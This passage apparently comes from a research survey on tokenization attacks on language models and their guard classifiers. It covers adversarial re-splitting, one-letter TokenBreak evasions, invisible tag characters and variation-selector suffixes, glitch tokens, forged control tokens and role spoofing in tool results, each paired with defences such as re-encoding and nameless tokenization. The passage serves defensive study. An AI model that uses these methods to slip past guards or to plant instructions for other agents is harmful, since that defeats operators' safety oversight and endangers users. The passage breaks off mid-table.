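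These three models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. Ghosh and Jyothi's results suggest that newer models still understand unusual splits, but their study measured question answering, and it remains unclear how often current models fail to refuse a re-split request.

### Guard classifiers and intercepted requests

Geh and colleagues also gave the re-split requests to two guard classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Each shares a tokenizer with one of the chat models, so the researchers could reuse the splits AdvTok had found for that model. Llama Guard missed 3% of AdvBench requests in their canonical split and 16% in the new one. On Masterkey, the figures were 33% and 56%. ShieldGemma missed 53% of AdvBench requests before any attack and 63% with the new splits. AdvTok had not tuned the splits against either classifier, so an attacker who did might get more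 requests past them.

Llama Guard seems to have learned to associate the odd wording of jailbreaks with unsafe requests. When Geh and colleagues applied the attacks to harmless questions, it gave the questions an average probability of being unsafe of 0.57 with GCG's additions, 0.95 with FFA's and 0.03 with AdvTok. AdvTok re-splits a request without adding odd wording, and its average was about the same as for the unaltered questions.

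In another test, an attacker intercepts a user's harmless request and appends an instruction to print an offensive sentence. The attacker re-splits only the appended text, and the user's words keep their canonical split. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and sentence, re-splitting raised the attack's success rate from 6% to 77% on Llama 3, from 37% to 75% on Gemma 2, and from 24% to 48% on OLMo 2.

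To carry out the attack in this test, someone would need to alter the input after tokenization or intercept a request that already consists of token identifiers. Ordinary indirect prompt injection would not be enough, because text planted in a web page reaches the victim's software as characters, and the victim's tokenizer then determines the split.

### Who can use the attack

Adversarial tokenization is limited mainly by the attacker's need to submit token identifiers. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks, notes that hosted services usually accept only text strings. Many services also withhold the probabilities that the search needs.

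This limit doesn't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model, but that person can also remove the model's refusals by training it further, so the attack adds little. The attack matters more for hosted services that accept token identifiers, and for developers who want to know how deeply their safety training has changed a model.

An output filter can still catch the resulting answer. Zheng and colleagues found that models answer in normal tokens even when the prompt is split unusually, unless trained to produce fragmented output. Either way, the prompt's split doesn't affect a filter that checks the finished answer as text.

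### Converting the input back to the canonical split

A service that accepts token identifiers can convert them to text and run its own tokenizer on the result. If an attacker submits peng+uin, the service recovers "penguin" and gives the model p+enguin. This also protects a guard classifier, as long as it receives the re-encoded text and not the attacker's tokens.

Geh and colleagues say that re-encoding solves the problem completely only if each text corresponds to a single sequence of identifiers, which is not the case for most deployed models. They count 8,381 pairs of identifiers that stand for the same string in Gemma 2's vocabulary, 121,995 in OLMo 2's and 309,862 in Llama 3's. These collisions seem to be more of a drawback for legitimate customers than a gap in the defence. Re-encoding replaces whichever identifier an attacker submits with the one the tokenizer normally uses, but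 it does the same to a customer who chose the other identifier for a legitimate reason.

The service also has to re-encode the text as a whole. A tokenizer may merge characters across the point where two pieces of text meet, so token sequences that are canonical separately may not be canonical when joined. Attack researchers made a similar mistake when they checked a suffix found by search on its own and missed merges with the surrounding text. *AdversariaLLM* reports that fixing this and other tokenization errors raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models.

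Re-encoding also rules out some useful splits. Llama 3.1 normally groups the digits of a long number from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100+000+0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as 1+000+000, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting code into characters raised accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9% on identifying what the code does. An operator could keep these benefits by applying such splits itself after re-encoding, without letting customers choose arbitrary ones.

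### Training on many splits

Re-encoding can't protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can skip the step. The alternative is to train the model on several splits of the same text. Steger, Li and colleagues did this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly with canonical splits, 64.2% with random splits, and only 6.1% with splits chosen to cause errors by a version of Geh and colleagues' search. Fine-tuning on random splits instead raised accuracy under the same kind of attack to 69.6%. Accuracy on canonical splits hardly changed, and the trained model takes no longer to run.

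An earlier method of choosing random splits repeatedly divides one token into two, and both halves must be in the vocabulary. In an example from Steger and colleagues, it can't split "revolution" into re+vol+ution because the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution". A model trained this way never encounters such splits, but an attacker can still use them. The better method chooses with equal probability among all splits at a given distance.

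Training may not have to cover every language. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on English text split into tokens in multiple ways also made models more reliable in other languages.

Neither study tested refusals. A model that better understands re-split requests could also give better answers to harmful ones, so developers would probably need to include varied splits in refusal training. Geh and colleagues go further and suggest building safety into pretraining.

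### Recovering knowledge that developers removed

Like refusal training, model editing and unlearning may apply mainly to canonical splits. Model editing replaces a fact that a model has learned, and unlearning removes one, for example after a person asks for their data to be deleted. Many techniques find the parts of the network that seem to store the fact and change only those. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, tested six such techniques on five open-weight models. They split each question in 30 random ways, and on average 38.6% of the splits still produced the old answer. The rate ranged from about 20% to 59%, depending on the model, technique and dataset.

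The average understates how much knowledge survives an edit, because some splits fail to produce the right answer even before the edit. In one test on Llama 3, 70.1% of alternative splits produced the old answer before editing and 43.8% did afterwards, so the edit removed less than two fifths of the old answers.

An attacker wouldn't normally know which facts a developer had changed, or what the old answers were. Baser and colleagues' attack, Toketive, tries to find out both from the released model alone. It compares the model's internal state under each new split with its state under the canonical one. If the two states are very similar, the edit probably still applies; if they are very different, the model may no longer recall the fact at all. Toketive therefore looks for splits between these extremes:

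1. It asks the question with 20 such splits. If fewer than a tenth of them produce the model's current answer, it concludes that someone has changed the fact.
2. It then collects 50 splits that are closer to the canonical one, discards those that give the current answer, and takes the most common remaining answer as the original.

Toketive's F1 score for detecting changes, which penalises both missed changes and false alarms, was 84.2%, compared with 66.7% for the best alternative. Its first guess at the original answer was right 60.9% of the time, and the original was among its five most common answers 74.5% of the time. With purely random splits, these figures were 30.7% and 36.9%. The tests used public facts, so they don't directly measure how well the attack would recover private data. Like AdvTok, Toketive requires control over the model's tokens. It also needs access to the model's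 internal states, which text-only services don't expose.

A developer can repeat the edit for each split that still reveals the old answer. In a test on Llama 3, this reduced the share of splits that recovered the answer, but it also disturbed closely related facts:

| Method | Splits recovering the old answer | Effect on related facts |
|---|---|---|
| One edit | 32% | 1.0× |
| Two rounds | 14% | 3.3× |
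| Three rounds | 9% | 6.7× |
| Four rounds | 4% | 8.6× |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2× |

Baser and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main tests, partly because it disturbs so much else, but in this comparison it did better than three rounds of editing on both measures. This is a hard test because the model represents the related facts almost identically to the target, and the damage to more distant knowledge may be smaller.

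## Characters that the filter and the model read differently

An attacker who can send only text can still exploit differences between a guard classifier and the model behind it. The attacker needs text that the guard rates as harmless but the model still interprets correctly. Such text may look like a typing error or contain invisible characters.

### One extra letter

*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) shows that putting a single letter in front of certain words can get text past classifiers. For example, a classifier that screens comments for abuse might rely on the token "idiot". If someone writes "hidiot", many tokenizers split it into "hid" and "iot", which removes the token the classifier relied on. A person still recognises the word, and a large language model usually does too.

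The attack program tests each word of a text separately. If the classifier flags a word, or isn't confident enough that it is harmless, the program tries different letters in front of the word until the classifier confidently rates it harmless. The program needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights.

Schulz and colleagues tested nine classifiers, three each for prompt injection, spam and toxic comments. In each group, one classifier used byte-pair encoding (BPE), one used WordPiece and one used Unigram. Each classifier received 1,000 harmful samples.

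| Task | Tokenizer | Detected before the attack | Share of these missed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62.2% | 2.1% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 58.8% | 11.9% |
| Prompt injection | Unigram | 35.6% | 0% |
| Spam | BPE | 98.1% | 4.3% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 99.2% | 78.9% |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.8% | 0% |
| Toxicity | BPE | 78.4% | 25.3% |
| Toxicity | WordPiece | 78.5% | 76.1% |
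| Toxicity | Unigram | 87.7% | 0% |

WordPiece works through a word from left to right and takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits at each point, so an extra letter at the front can change how the rest of the word is split. In BPE, the merge rules may join the new letter to the start of the word. Unigram instead gives every token a probability, based on how common it is in training text, and chooses the most probable split of the whole word. It split "hidiot" into h+idiot, keeping the insult intact.

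A Unigram classifier isn't necessarily the best choice, even though the attack had a success rate of zero against it. The Unigram classifier for prompt injection missed almost two thirds of the unaltered prompts. Even under attack, the BPE classifier caught about 61% of the prompts and the WordPiece one about 52%. The study included only one classifier for each combination of task and tokenizer, so differences in training may explain part of the results. According to *The TokenBreak Attack*, an account by HiddenLayer, the security company behind the study, the researchers noticed the tokenizer's role only after comparing classifiers that had resisted the attack with those that had not.

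There is less evidence that the altered prompts still work on their target. Schulz and colleagues demonstrated this for prompt injection with only two prompts and one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model responded to the altered prompts much as it did to the originals, but it revealed no secret information in either version. For one prompt it translated the words "the prompt above" into French, and for the other it declined to reveal a password.

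### A Unigram guard misled

Also in June 2025, Chester (2025) showed in *Tokenization Confusion* that a Unigram tokenizer can be a weakness too. Chester, who works for the security company SpecterOps, examined Prompt Guard 2, Meta's 86-million-parameter classifier for detecting prompt injection. It belongs to the DeBERTa family, which Schulz and colleagues recommend for its resistance to their attack.

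Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer removes all spaces before it splits the text. Its Unigram algorithm can usually recover the words, but a neighbouring word can make it split in the wrong place. When Chester put "ass" before "ignore", the tokenizer split the resulting "assignore" into "assign" and "ore". The target model's BPE tokenizer keeps the spaces, so the model still receives "ignore" as a word.

Chester used a program that shows how much each token contributes to the classifier's decision. In a typical attack prompt, "previous" and "instruction" contributed most. Chester reworded the prompt so that the letters of these words fell into different tokens, and Prompt Guard 2 rated the result as 82% likely to be safe. Qwen 2.5 still interpreted the prompt correctly, and its reasoning included a plan to follow it. For another prompt, a search through the tokenizer's vocabulary found additions that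 raised the safety rating to 99%.

These are individual examples, and Chester reports no overall success rate. There is also no reliable method for finding prompts that the target will also understand, a limitation that Schulz and colleagues emphasise as well. But the examples show that Unigram's resistance to an extra letter doesn't extend to other changes. Hyphens inside a few key words also caused Prompt Guard 2 to wrongly rate a prompt as 98.9% likely to be safe.

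### Small guards and large models

The small size of most guard classifiers may explain much of the gap. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school mathematics problems with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for the largest Qwen3 model they tested this way, with 32 billion parameters, and from 58.9% to 24.0% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion. Answering a question is a different task from classifying a prompt, but a guard with 86 million parameters probably handles fragments no better than the model it protects.

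Zhuo and colleagues also inserted invisible characters into exam questions, as a way to stop students from pasting the questions into a chatbot. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved 95.6% of the unaltered problems, 57.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a much larger model, still solved 70.6% with three. An attacker may therefore be able to add enough invisible characters to defeat a guard without stopping a strong model from understanding the request.

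When models wrote out a clean copy of a problem before solving it, they produced whole words rather than one character at a time. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the models probably recover the meaning internally before writing. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% when it was told to remove the noise before answering, and to 78.8% when it was shown a worked example. An attacker could include such an instruction, though the guard would also receive it.

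The way a guard reports its verdict can also affect how well it resists an attack. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested an attack that splits words with emoji. The attack disrupted Llama Guard, which writes out its verdict, but had little effect on a guard that calculates a score from the probabilities of particular tokens. Harmful answers even became slightly easier for that guard to detect.

### Invisible characters

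Unicode, the standard computers use to represent the world's writing systems, gives each character a number. It includes an old set called tag characters, with a counterpart for every letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard. Almost no font displays them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), so a sentence written in them doesn't show on the screen. The paper proposes a harmless use in which a teacher hides an instruction in an assignment and can tell from the answers which students pasted the whole text into a chatbot.

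Tokenizers turn tag characters into byte tokens, as they do with other rare characters. In DeepSeek's tokenizer, for example, the first two tokens are the same for every tag character and the rest depend on the letter, so the hidden message has a regular pattern that a model can learn to decode. Yeung credits Riley Goodside with discovering the attack in 2023 and shows it working on DeepSeek's chatbot. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration that used hidden tags to extract data from Microsoft Copilot through concealed links.

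Variation selectors are another set of invisible characters. They change the appearance of the character before them, for example by turning a plain check mark into a coloured emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, and they have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. They also survive copying, so a user can paste hidden text into a chat without knowing it.

### An invisible adversarial suffix

In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built invisible adversarial suffixes from variation selectors. As in GCG, a program searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing; the string doesn't spell out a message. The program starts with random selectors, changes ten neighbouring ones at a time, and keeps each change that makes an opening word such as "Sure" more likely.

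This search is clumsier than GCG because most selectors take up three or four tokens, which the program can't change separately. The strings are therefore long, with 800 selectors for most models and 1,200 for Llama 3.1, or more than 3,000 tokens. When a string works for one request, the program uses it as a starting point for requests that haven't succeeded yet.

Gao and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on four open-weight models. Another model scored the answers, and only those that received 10 out of 10 counted as successes.

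| Model | Request alone | Random selectors | Selectors found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The search allowed repeated attempts at each request, which raises the success rates. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results do not cover newer models. They also do not show whether the strings transfer to closed models.

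The same method made all four models carry out an attacker's task instead of the user's in each of 50 prompt injection tests. The attacker's instruction was visible in the prompt as ordinary text, and only the selectors, which made the model more likely to follow it, were invisible. On Vicuna, random selectors were enough in 56% of the tests.

### Hidden instructions and newer models

In a study published in March 2026, Graves tested hidden messages on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each prompt contained one of 30 trivia questions and an invisible instruction to give a different answer. A model failed if it gave only the hidden answer. Half of the hidden instructions used tag characters. The rest used a binary code with eight invisible characters per letter, in which one character stood for 0 and another for 1.

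Some prompts gave no hint of the hidden text. Others told the model which invisible characters were present or explained how to decode them. Graves ran every test with and without a tool for executing Python code and collected 8,308 answers in total. The table shows how often each model followed the hidden instruction, averaged over both codes and all levels of hint.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
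|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With the tool, a model could write a short program to decode the message. Given the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction encoded in tags and 48% to 68% of those in binary, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those in tags and about 70% of those in binary. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers or training data explain these results, but did not test this. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a text could include both codes.

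These averages overstate the danger from a web page or an email, because most of the prompts contained a hint. Without a hint, the models followed at most 1.1% of the hidden instructions when they had no tool, and between 0% and 11% when they had a tool. The hints were in the system prompt, and someone who only plants text in a page can't normally change that. A visible hint on the page might work, but it would defeat much of the purpose of hiding the instruction.

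Compared with a plain request, hidden text telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions made Claude Opus 4 less likely to comply (23.9% against 32.0%), perhaps because developers train models to resist this phrase, but made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to comply (59.6% against 43.7%). Newer models have since replaced all five that Graves tested, none of which were open-weight.

### Glitch tokens

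A model can mishandle an ordinary-looking word if it never properly learned the word's token. In 2023, GPT-4 couldn't repeat the string "davidjl" when a space stood before it, and wrote "jndl" or "jspb" instead. Willison explains in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the string had its own token, possibly because a user with a similar name had posted more than 163,000 times in a Reddit forum about counting.

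Such glitch tokens arise when developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection gets its own token, but it may be very rare in the second. A token's vector acquires meaning during training only if the token occurs in the training text. Otherwise the vector stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, and it carries little information about what the token stands for.

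Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find glitch tokens automatically. They looked for tokens whose vectors were unusually short or similar to those of tokens the model had definitely never seen, then prompted the model to repeat each suspect. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Usually between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary met this test.

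Two of the older models in the study illustrate the cause. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer, which was built from different data than GPT-J was trained on, and had 200 confirmed glitch tokens among 999 suspects. GPT-NeoX used a tokenizer built from its own training data and had 10 among 993. BPE can also leave behind useless fragments. GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building the full name that hardly ever occurs by itself.

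Yeung writes that glitch tokens could once make models reveal their system instructions or disregard their guidelines, but now often have little effect because modern training corrects many of the problems. Many of the remaining glitch tokens have vectors of almost zero length, so they add almost nothing to the meaning of a prompt. They can still help an attacker get a banned string past a blocklist or keep a punctuation mark out of a forged tool call.

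Newer measurements suggest that the problem is larger, at least in open-weight models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten of these models to repeat, spell and count the characters in every token in their vocabularies. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens failed at least one task. This criterion is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, since models can have difficulty spelling even familiar words or counting their letters because they receive tokens rather than individual letters. Between 15% and 29% of the failures involved only the counting task.

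Tang and colleagues also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model, and 23.4% of the answers were unsafe. A repair that changed the tokens but not the text lowered the figure to 6.1%, so the tokens caused most of the unsafe answers. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a slightly earlier study by the same group, reports a larger effect. Its repair reduced the unsafe rate from 96.36% to 2.87%. It also found that glitch tokens affected commercial models and moderation systems. The difference between 23% and 96% is probably due to the choice of tokens, prompts and models. Most glitch tokens cause only odd mistakes, but a carefully chosen one can weaken some models' refusals.

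Strange answers can have causes other than glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* lists Claude Opus 5 among the current models with glitch tokens, but the case it cites, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, involves a short phrase in everyday words that refers to text below and provides none. The model seems to continue the unfinished prompt instead of answering it.

*GlitchPatch* repairs each glitch token by replacing it with another split of the same text. A program tests the possible splits in advance and records the one that works best. The service then swaps it in whenever the token appears. This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, left normal tokens unchanged and added less than 0.1% to the average response time. Deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens did more harm than good. In one Qwen model, for instance, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure",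 which the model handles well.

The swap has to come after any step that converts the input back to its canonical split, because that step would otherwise restore the glitch token. Developers also have to rebuild the list whenever they change the model or the tokenizer. Building it took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight graphics processors. In the same Qwen model, 5% of glitch tokens had no alternative split, so the swap could not fix them.

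### Cleaning the text

Unicode normalisation converts different encodings of the same character to one standard form. A common version, NFKC, also replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones, which leaves attackers fewer ways to disguise a word. It can damage legitimate text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. NFKC doesn't remove tag characters or variation selectors, or convert a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter that looks the same.

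A service therefore has to remove invisible characters in a separate step. Graves recommends deleting all tag characters before the text reaches the model. This does little harm, although the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales depend on them. Deleting every zero-width character would do more, because Indic scripts use some of them to control how letters join, and many emoji use one to combine several symbols. Variation selectors also have legitimate uses, such as choosing between written forms of some Japanese characters.

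Graves suggests looking for the patterns that attackers use instead of banning whole classes of characters. For example, a variation selector after an emoji is normal, but 800 in a row are not. A filter could keep each selector that follows a character it can modify and delete the rest. This would remove Gao and colleagues' strings and most of the noise in Zhuo and colleagues' exam questions.

A complete list of invisible characters is hard to make. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters that Unicode classifies as "control" or "format" and found that 130 were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Some of these may be visible in other programs. A filter that removed only characters in those two classes would miss variation selectors, which belong to neither. Removing invisible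 characters does not help against ordinary letters in white or tiny type, a trick that has also appeared in court papers.

The guard and the model should receive the same cleaned text. Prompt Guard 2 removed spaces from only the guard's copy to clean it, which let the guard and the model split the same prompt into different words.

Giving the guard the same tokenizer as the target would prevent that mismatch. It probably wouldn't stop TokenBreak, because most target models use BPE and may also receive "hidiot" as hid+iot. They still respond to the intended meaning, so the guard's training data also needs to include misspelled and broken-up words. A shared tokenizer also limits the guard to one family of models, so an operator that changes the target may have to train a new guard.

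Schulz and colleagues propose a defense that needs no retraining. A Unigram tokenizer first splits the text, and a program then translates each piece into the classifier's own tokens. Across the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers, this reduced the attack's average success rate from 33.1% to 12.6%. It worked best for WordPiece, where the rate for spam fell from 78.9% to 29.7%. The rate for the BPE spam classifier hardly changed, falling from 4.3% to 4.1%. Chester's results suggest that attackers could try to mislead the added Unigram tokenizer.

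Another option is treating unusual tokenization as a warning sign. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that measures the average number of characters per token, which is low for ciphers and other disguised text. Long invisible messages should be easy to catch this way, because each invisible character takes several tokens. A few extra letters are harder to detect. In one of Schulz and colleagues' examples, adding two letters raised the BPE token count from 11 to 13, which lowered the average only from about 3.7 characters to 3.3. The filter would also need a different threshold for languages that tokenizers normally break into many small pieces.

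## Forging the tokens that mark roles and turns

An attacker who can send only text may be able to insert a control token, one of the markers that separate messages, into a prompt by typing its name. If the tokenizer turns the typed name into the real token, a web page can appear to open a system message, or an email can appear to contain a tool's result.

### From typed text to control token

Every control token has a written name, usually a word or abbreviation inside brackets. The chat template writes these names into the conversation as text. Before splitting the rest of the text, the tokenizer looks up the names in a table and replaces each with its reserved identifier. The template needs this lookup, but the tokenizer usually applies it to the content of messages too, so it also converts names that an attacker typed. Makers of open-weight models publish the names and templates, so attackers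 don't have to guess them.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3. The twelve-character name of the token that opens a message can reach the model as one control token or as six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same text, so they look identical in the operator's logs. The tokenizer runs on the operator's server, so the operator decides which version the model receives. vLLM, a common program for running models, sends the model the control token.

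### Jailbreaks with forged turns

Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBreak*, used forged control tokens for jailbreaks. Their attack has four building blocks:

- It makes part of the user's message look like the start of the model's own answer, in which the model has already agreed to help.
- It compensates for the markers that the service's template adds around the message, which would otherwise disrupt the forged conversation.
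- It breaks up sensitive words so that a guard classifier misses them but a stronger model still understands them.
- It restores the attack when a service deletes control tokens from the input.

Zhu and colleagues sent 440 requests to four open-weight models from 2024 and compared MetaBreak with PAP, which rewrites a request persuasively, and GPTFuzzer, which searches for effective jailbreak wording. The table shows each attack's average success rate without a guard classifier and with each of three classifiers.

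| Method | No guard | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBreak | 62.0% | 51.5% | 59.7% | 40.7% |
| PAP | 56.8% | 47.8% | 53.1% | 16.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 61.6% | 13.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |

MetaBreak's advantage came mainly from getting past the guards and was small without one. Its success rates are weak evidence of how well it works on the most dangerous requests, because the models answered 28.0% of the requests without any attack, and MetaBreak did especially well on tasks such as writing a false advertisement or drafting a lease.

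On seven live services, the average success rate was 59.8%. It reached 94.1% on a chatbot running Llama 3.1 405B, 59.1% on Claude Opus 4 and 55.5% on GPT-4.1. On the two closed models, Zhu and colleagues could supply the false answer without forging any tokens, because the programming interfaces let customers label earlier messages as the assistant's. Newer models have since replaced both.

Deleting control tokens from the input reduced MetaBreak's average success rate to 26.4%, about the rate for plain requests. After Zhu and colleagues adapted the attack, the rate returned to roughly its earlier level. The adaptation requires access to the model's weights, so it works only against open-weight models, but those are also the models whose control tokens are public.

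### How many tokenizers are exposed

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, September 2026) audited the tokenizers of popular open-weight chat models. It started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and kept the 256 that had a usable chat template and loaded without running the publisher's own code. In all 256, some string in a user message produced a control token.

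Developers often recommend a setting that splits the names of control tokens into ordinary pieces. With it switched on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still forgeable. The rate was 84.7% for Qwen tokenizers and 72.2% for DeepSeek's, but zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The setting covers only tokens that the publisher has marked as "special", and many publishers don't mark the ones that enclose tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. It therefore often fails to protect agents from forged tokens in tool results, which carry most of the untrusted text they receive.

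Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in a separate survey of 400 popular chat models. The setting did not cover tool markers in 33 of the 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, and 255 of the models used one of those 33.

### An encoder that cannot produce control tokens

Yang and colleagues' repair gives the template and the message content different routes to the model:

1. A program copies the tokenizer and empties the table of control-token names. The copy, called the content encoder, splits ordinary text as before but has no way to turn a name into a control token.
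2. The program fills in the chat template with a placeholder for each message. Every control-token name in the result must therefore come from the template, and the program replaces it directly with the right identifier.
3. The program puts the messages back and sends all the remaining text through the content encoder. It keeps neighbouring pieces together, so the splits don't change where a message meets the template's own text.

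A control token is now "nameless": it still has an identifier and a vector, but no text produces it. If C is the set of control-token identifiers and E(t) is the set of identifiers that the content encoder produces for a text t, then

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

This follows from how the encoder works, so defenders don't have to list the strings an attacker might try. Yang and colleagues also tested 16,415 variations of control-token names, including some that Unicode normalisation turns back into the original. The ordinary tokenizers produced a control token for 27.3% of them, the recommended setting for 5.1%, and the content encoder for none. The repair needs no secret key, unlike a signed boundary.

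The repair also leaves the text intact, which matters to a programmer who asks about a log file full of such markers. On 200 questions about such text, models answered 59.9% correctly with the repair, 8.5% with ordinary tokenization and 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers. Ordinary tokenization does badly partly because a model that copies a marker may produce the token that ends its own turn. For harmless prompts without markers, the repair produced the same tokens as ordinary tokenization, so the model needs no retraining.

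The encoder guarantees only that nobody can create a control token by typing text. The model hasn't changed, so it may still follow an instruction written in ordinary words. Someone who can submit token identifiers directly can bypass the encoder.

### Mixed results against injection

To see how much the guarantee helps, Yang and colleagues gave five open-weight models 296 simple tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. The system message described only the task, while the text to be processed also contained an instruction to print a certain code. The attack succeeded if the code appeared in the answer.

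| Attack | Ordinary tokenization | Names deleted | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 92.8% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 7.4% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The repair hardly affected forged user turns because text that looked like a boundary was nearly as effective as a real one. Text that looked like the markers raised the bare instruction's success rate by 30.4 percentage points, and the real control tokens added another 7.1. Most of the 7.1 came from one model, Ministral 3 8B. With a differently worded instruction, the control tokens gave the attacker no advantage on average.

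The success rate of forged tool results fell sharply, but only two of the models have a template with a tool role. Ministral already almost never followed instructions in forged tool results, so the drop came from Qwen3.8 27B, where success fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. Qwen apparently gives much less weight to a tool result without genuine control tokens around it.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the repair raised the success rate of forged system messages from 25.7% to 90.9%, probably because it changes where the instruction ends up. Real control tokens put the instruction in a second system message, followed by an empty user turn. With the repair, all the same text stays inside the user's message, which the model is about to answer. On Qwen3.8, the success rate fell from 100% to 71.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

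Deleting the names worked better against forged user turns than the repair did, because it removes both the token and the text that looks like a boundary. But it also damages legitimate text, and MetaBreak shows that attackers can get around it.

### Why a defensive system message makes the repair more useful

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a system message that also told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

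| Model | Instruction alone | Forged user turn | Forged user turn with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

In the earlier test, the models often obeyed instructions anywhere in the user's message, so an attacker gained little by escaping from it. In the later test, Llama and Ministral ignored almost every instruction inside the message, but a real control token could end the message and make the instruction appear to come after it. The repair keeps the attacker's text inside the message, where the warning applies. On Qwen3.8, it reduced the success rate of forged tool results from 53.4% to 0.7%. It added no protection on GPT-OSS-20B, because that model disregarded the warning.

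Zhan and colleagues' experiments also suggest that control tokens matter most when there is reason to distrust the text. The researchers placed a forged system message inside a tool result and counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool. Each pair of prompts had identical text, but one encoded the forged markers as control tokens and the other as ordinary tokens. A marker takes more tokens to encode the ordinary way, so they split harmless words elsewhere in the control-token version into more tokens to make the two prompts equally long.

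| Model | Control tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 75.3% |

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In Yang and colleagues' first test, a forged user turn written in ordinary text already succeeded 99.7% of the time on this model, so the control token could hardly raise the success rate. In Zhan and colleagues' test, the control token raised it by 58 points.

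Qwen3 8B was less affected because it could infer from the text that a new turn seemed to have begun. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the difference grew from 8 points to 50. They found in three pairs of models that instruction tuning strengthened the preference for control tokens. During this training the tokens appear only at real boundaries, so a model can learn that a new instruction follows them.

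Encoding typed markers as ordinary text stops a simple forgery, but an attacker can recover most of its effect with a careful imitation. Zhan and colleagues searched through more than 100 other ways of writing the markers for each model, none of which produced a control token. The best ones succeeded between 70.4% and 92.2% of the time, 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points below the attacker's best result without the defence.

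### Imitations that fool current models

The services behind leading closed models generally convert typed control-token names into ordinary text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues found that imitations of these tokens still work on the models. They placed fake user messages with imitation markers in tool results from AgentDojo's simulated workplace. Models refuse some of the requested tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers also measured how often each model carried them out for the real user.

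| Model | Request from the user | Fake user message in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
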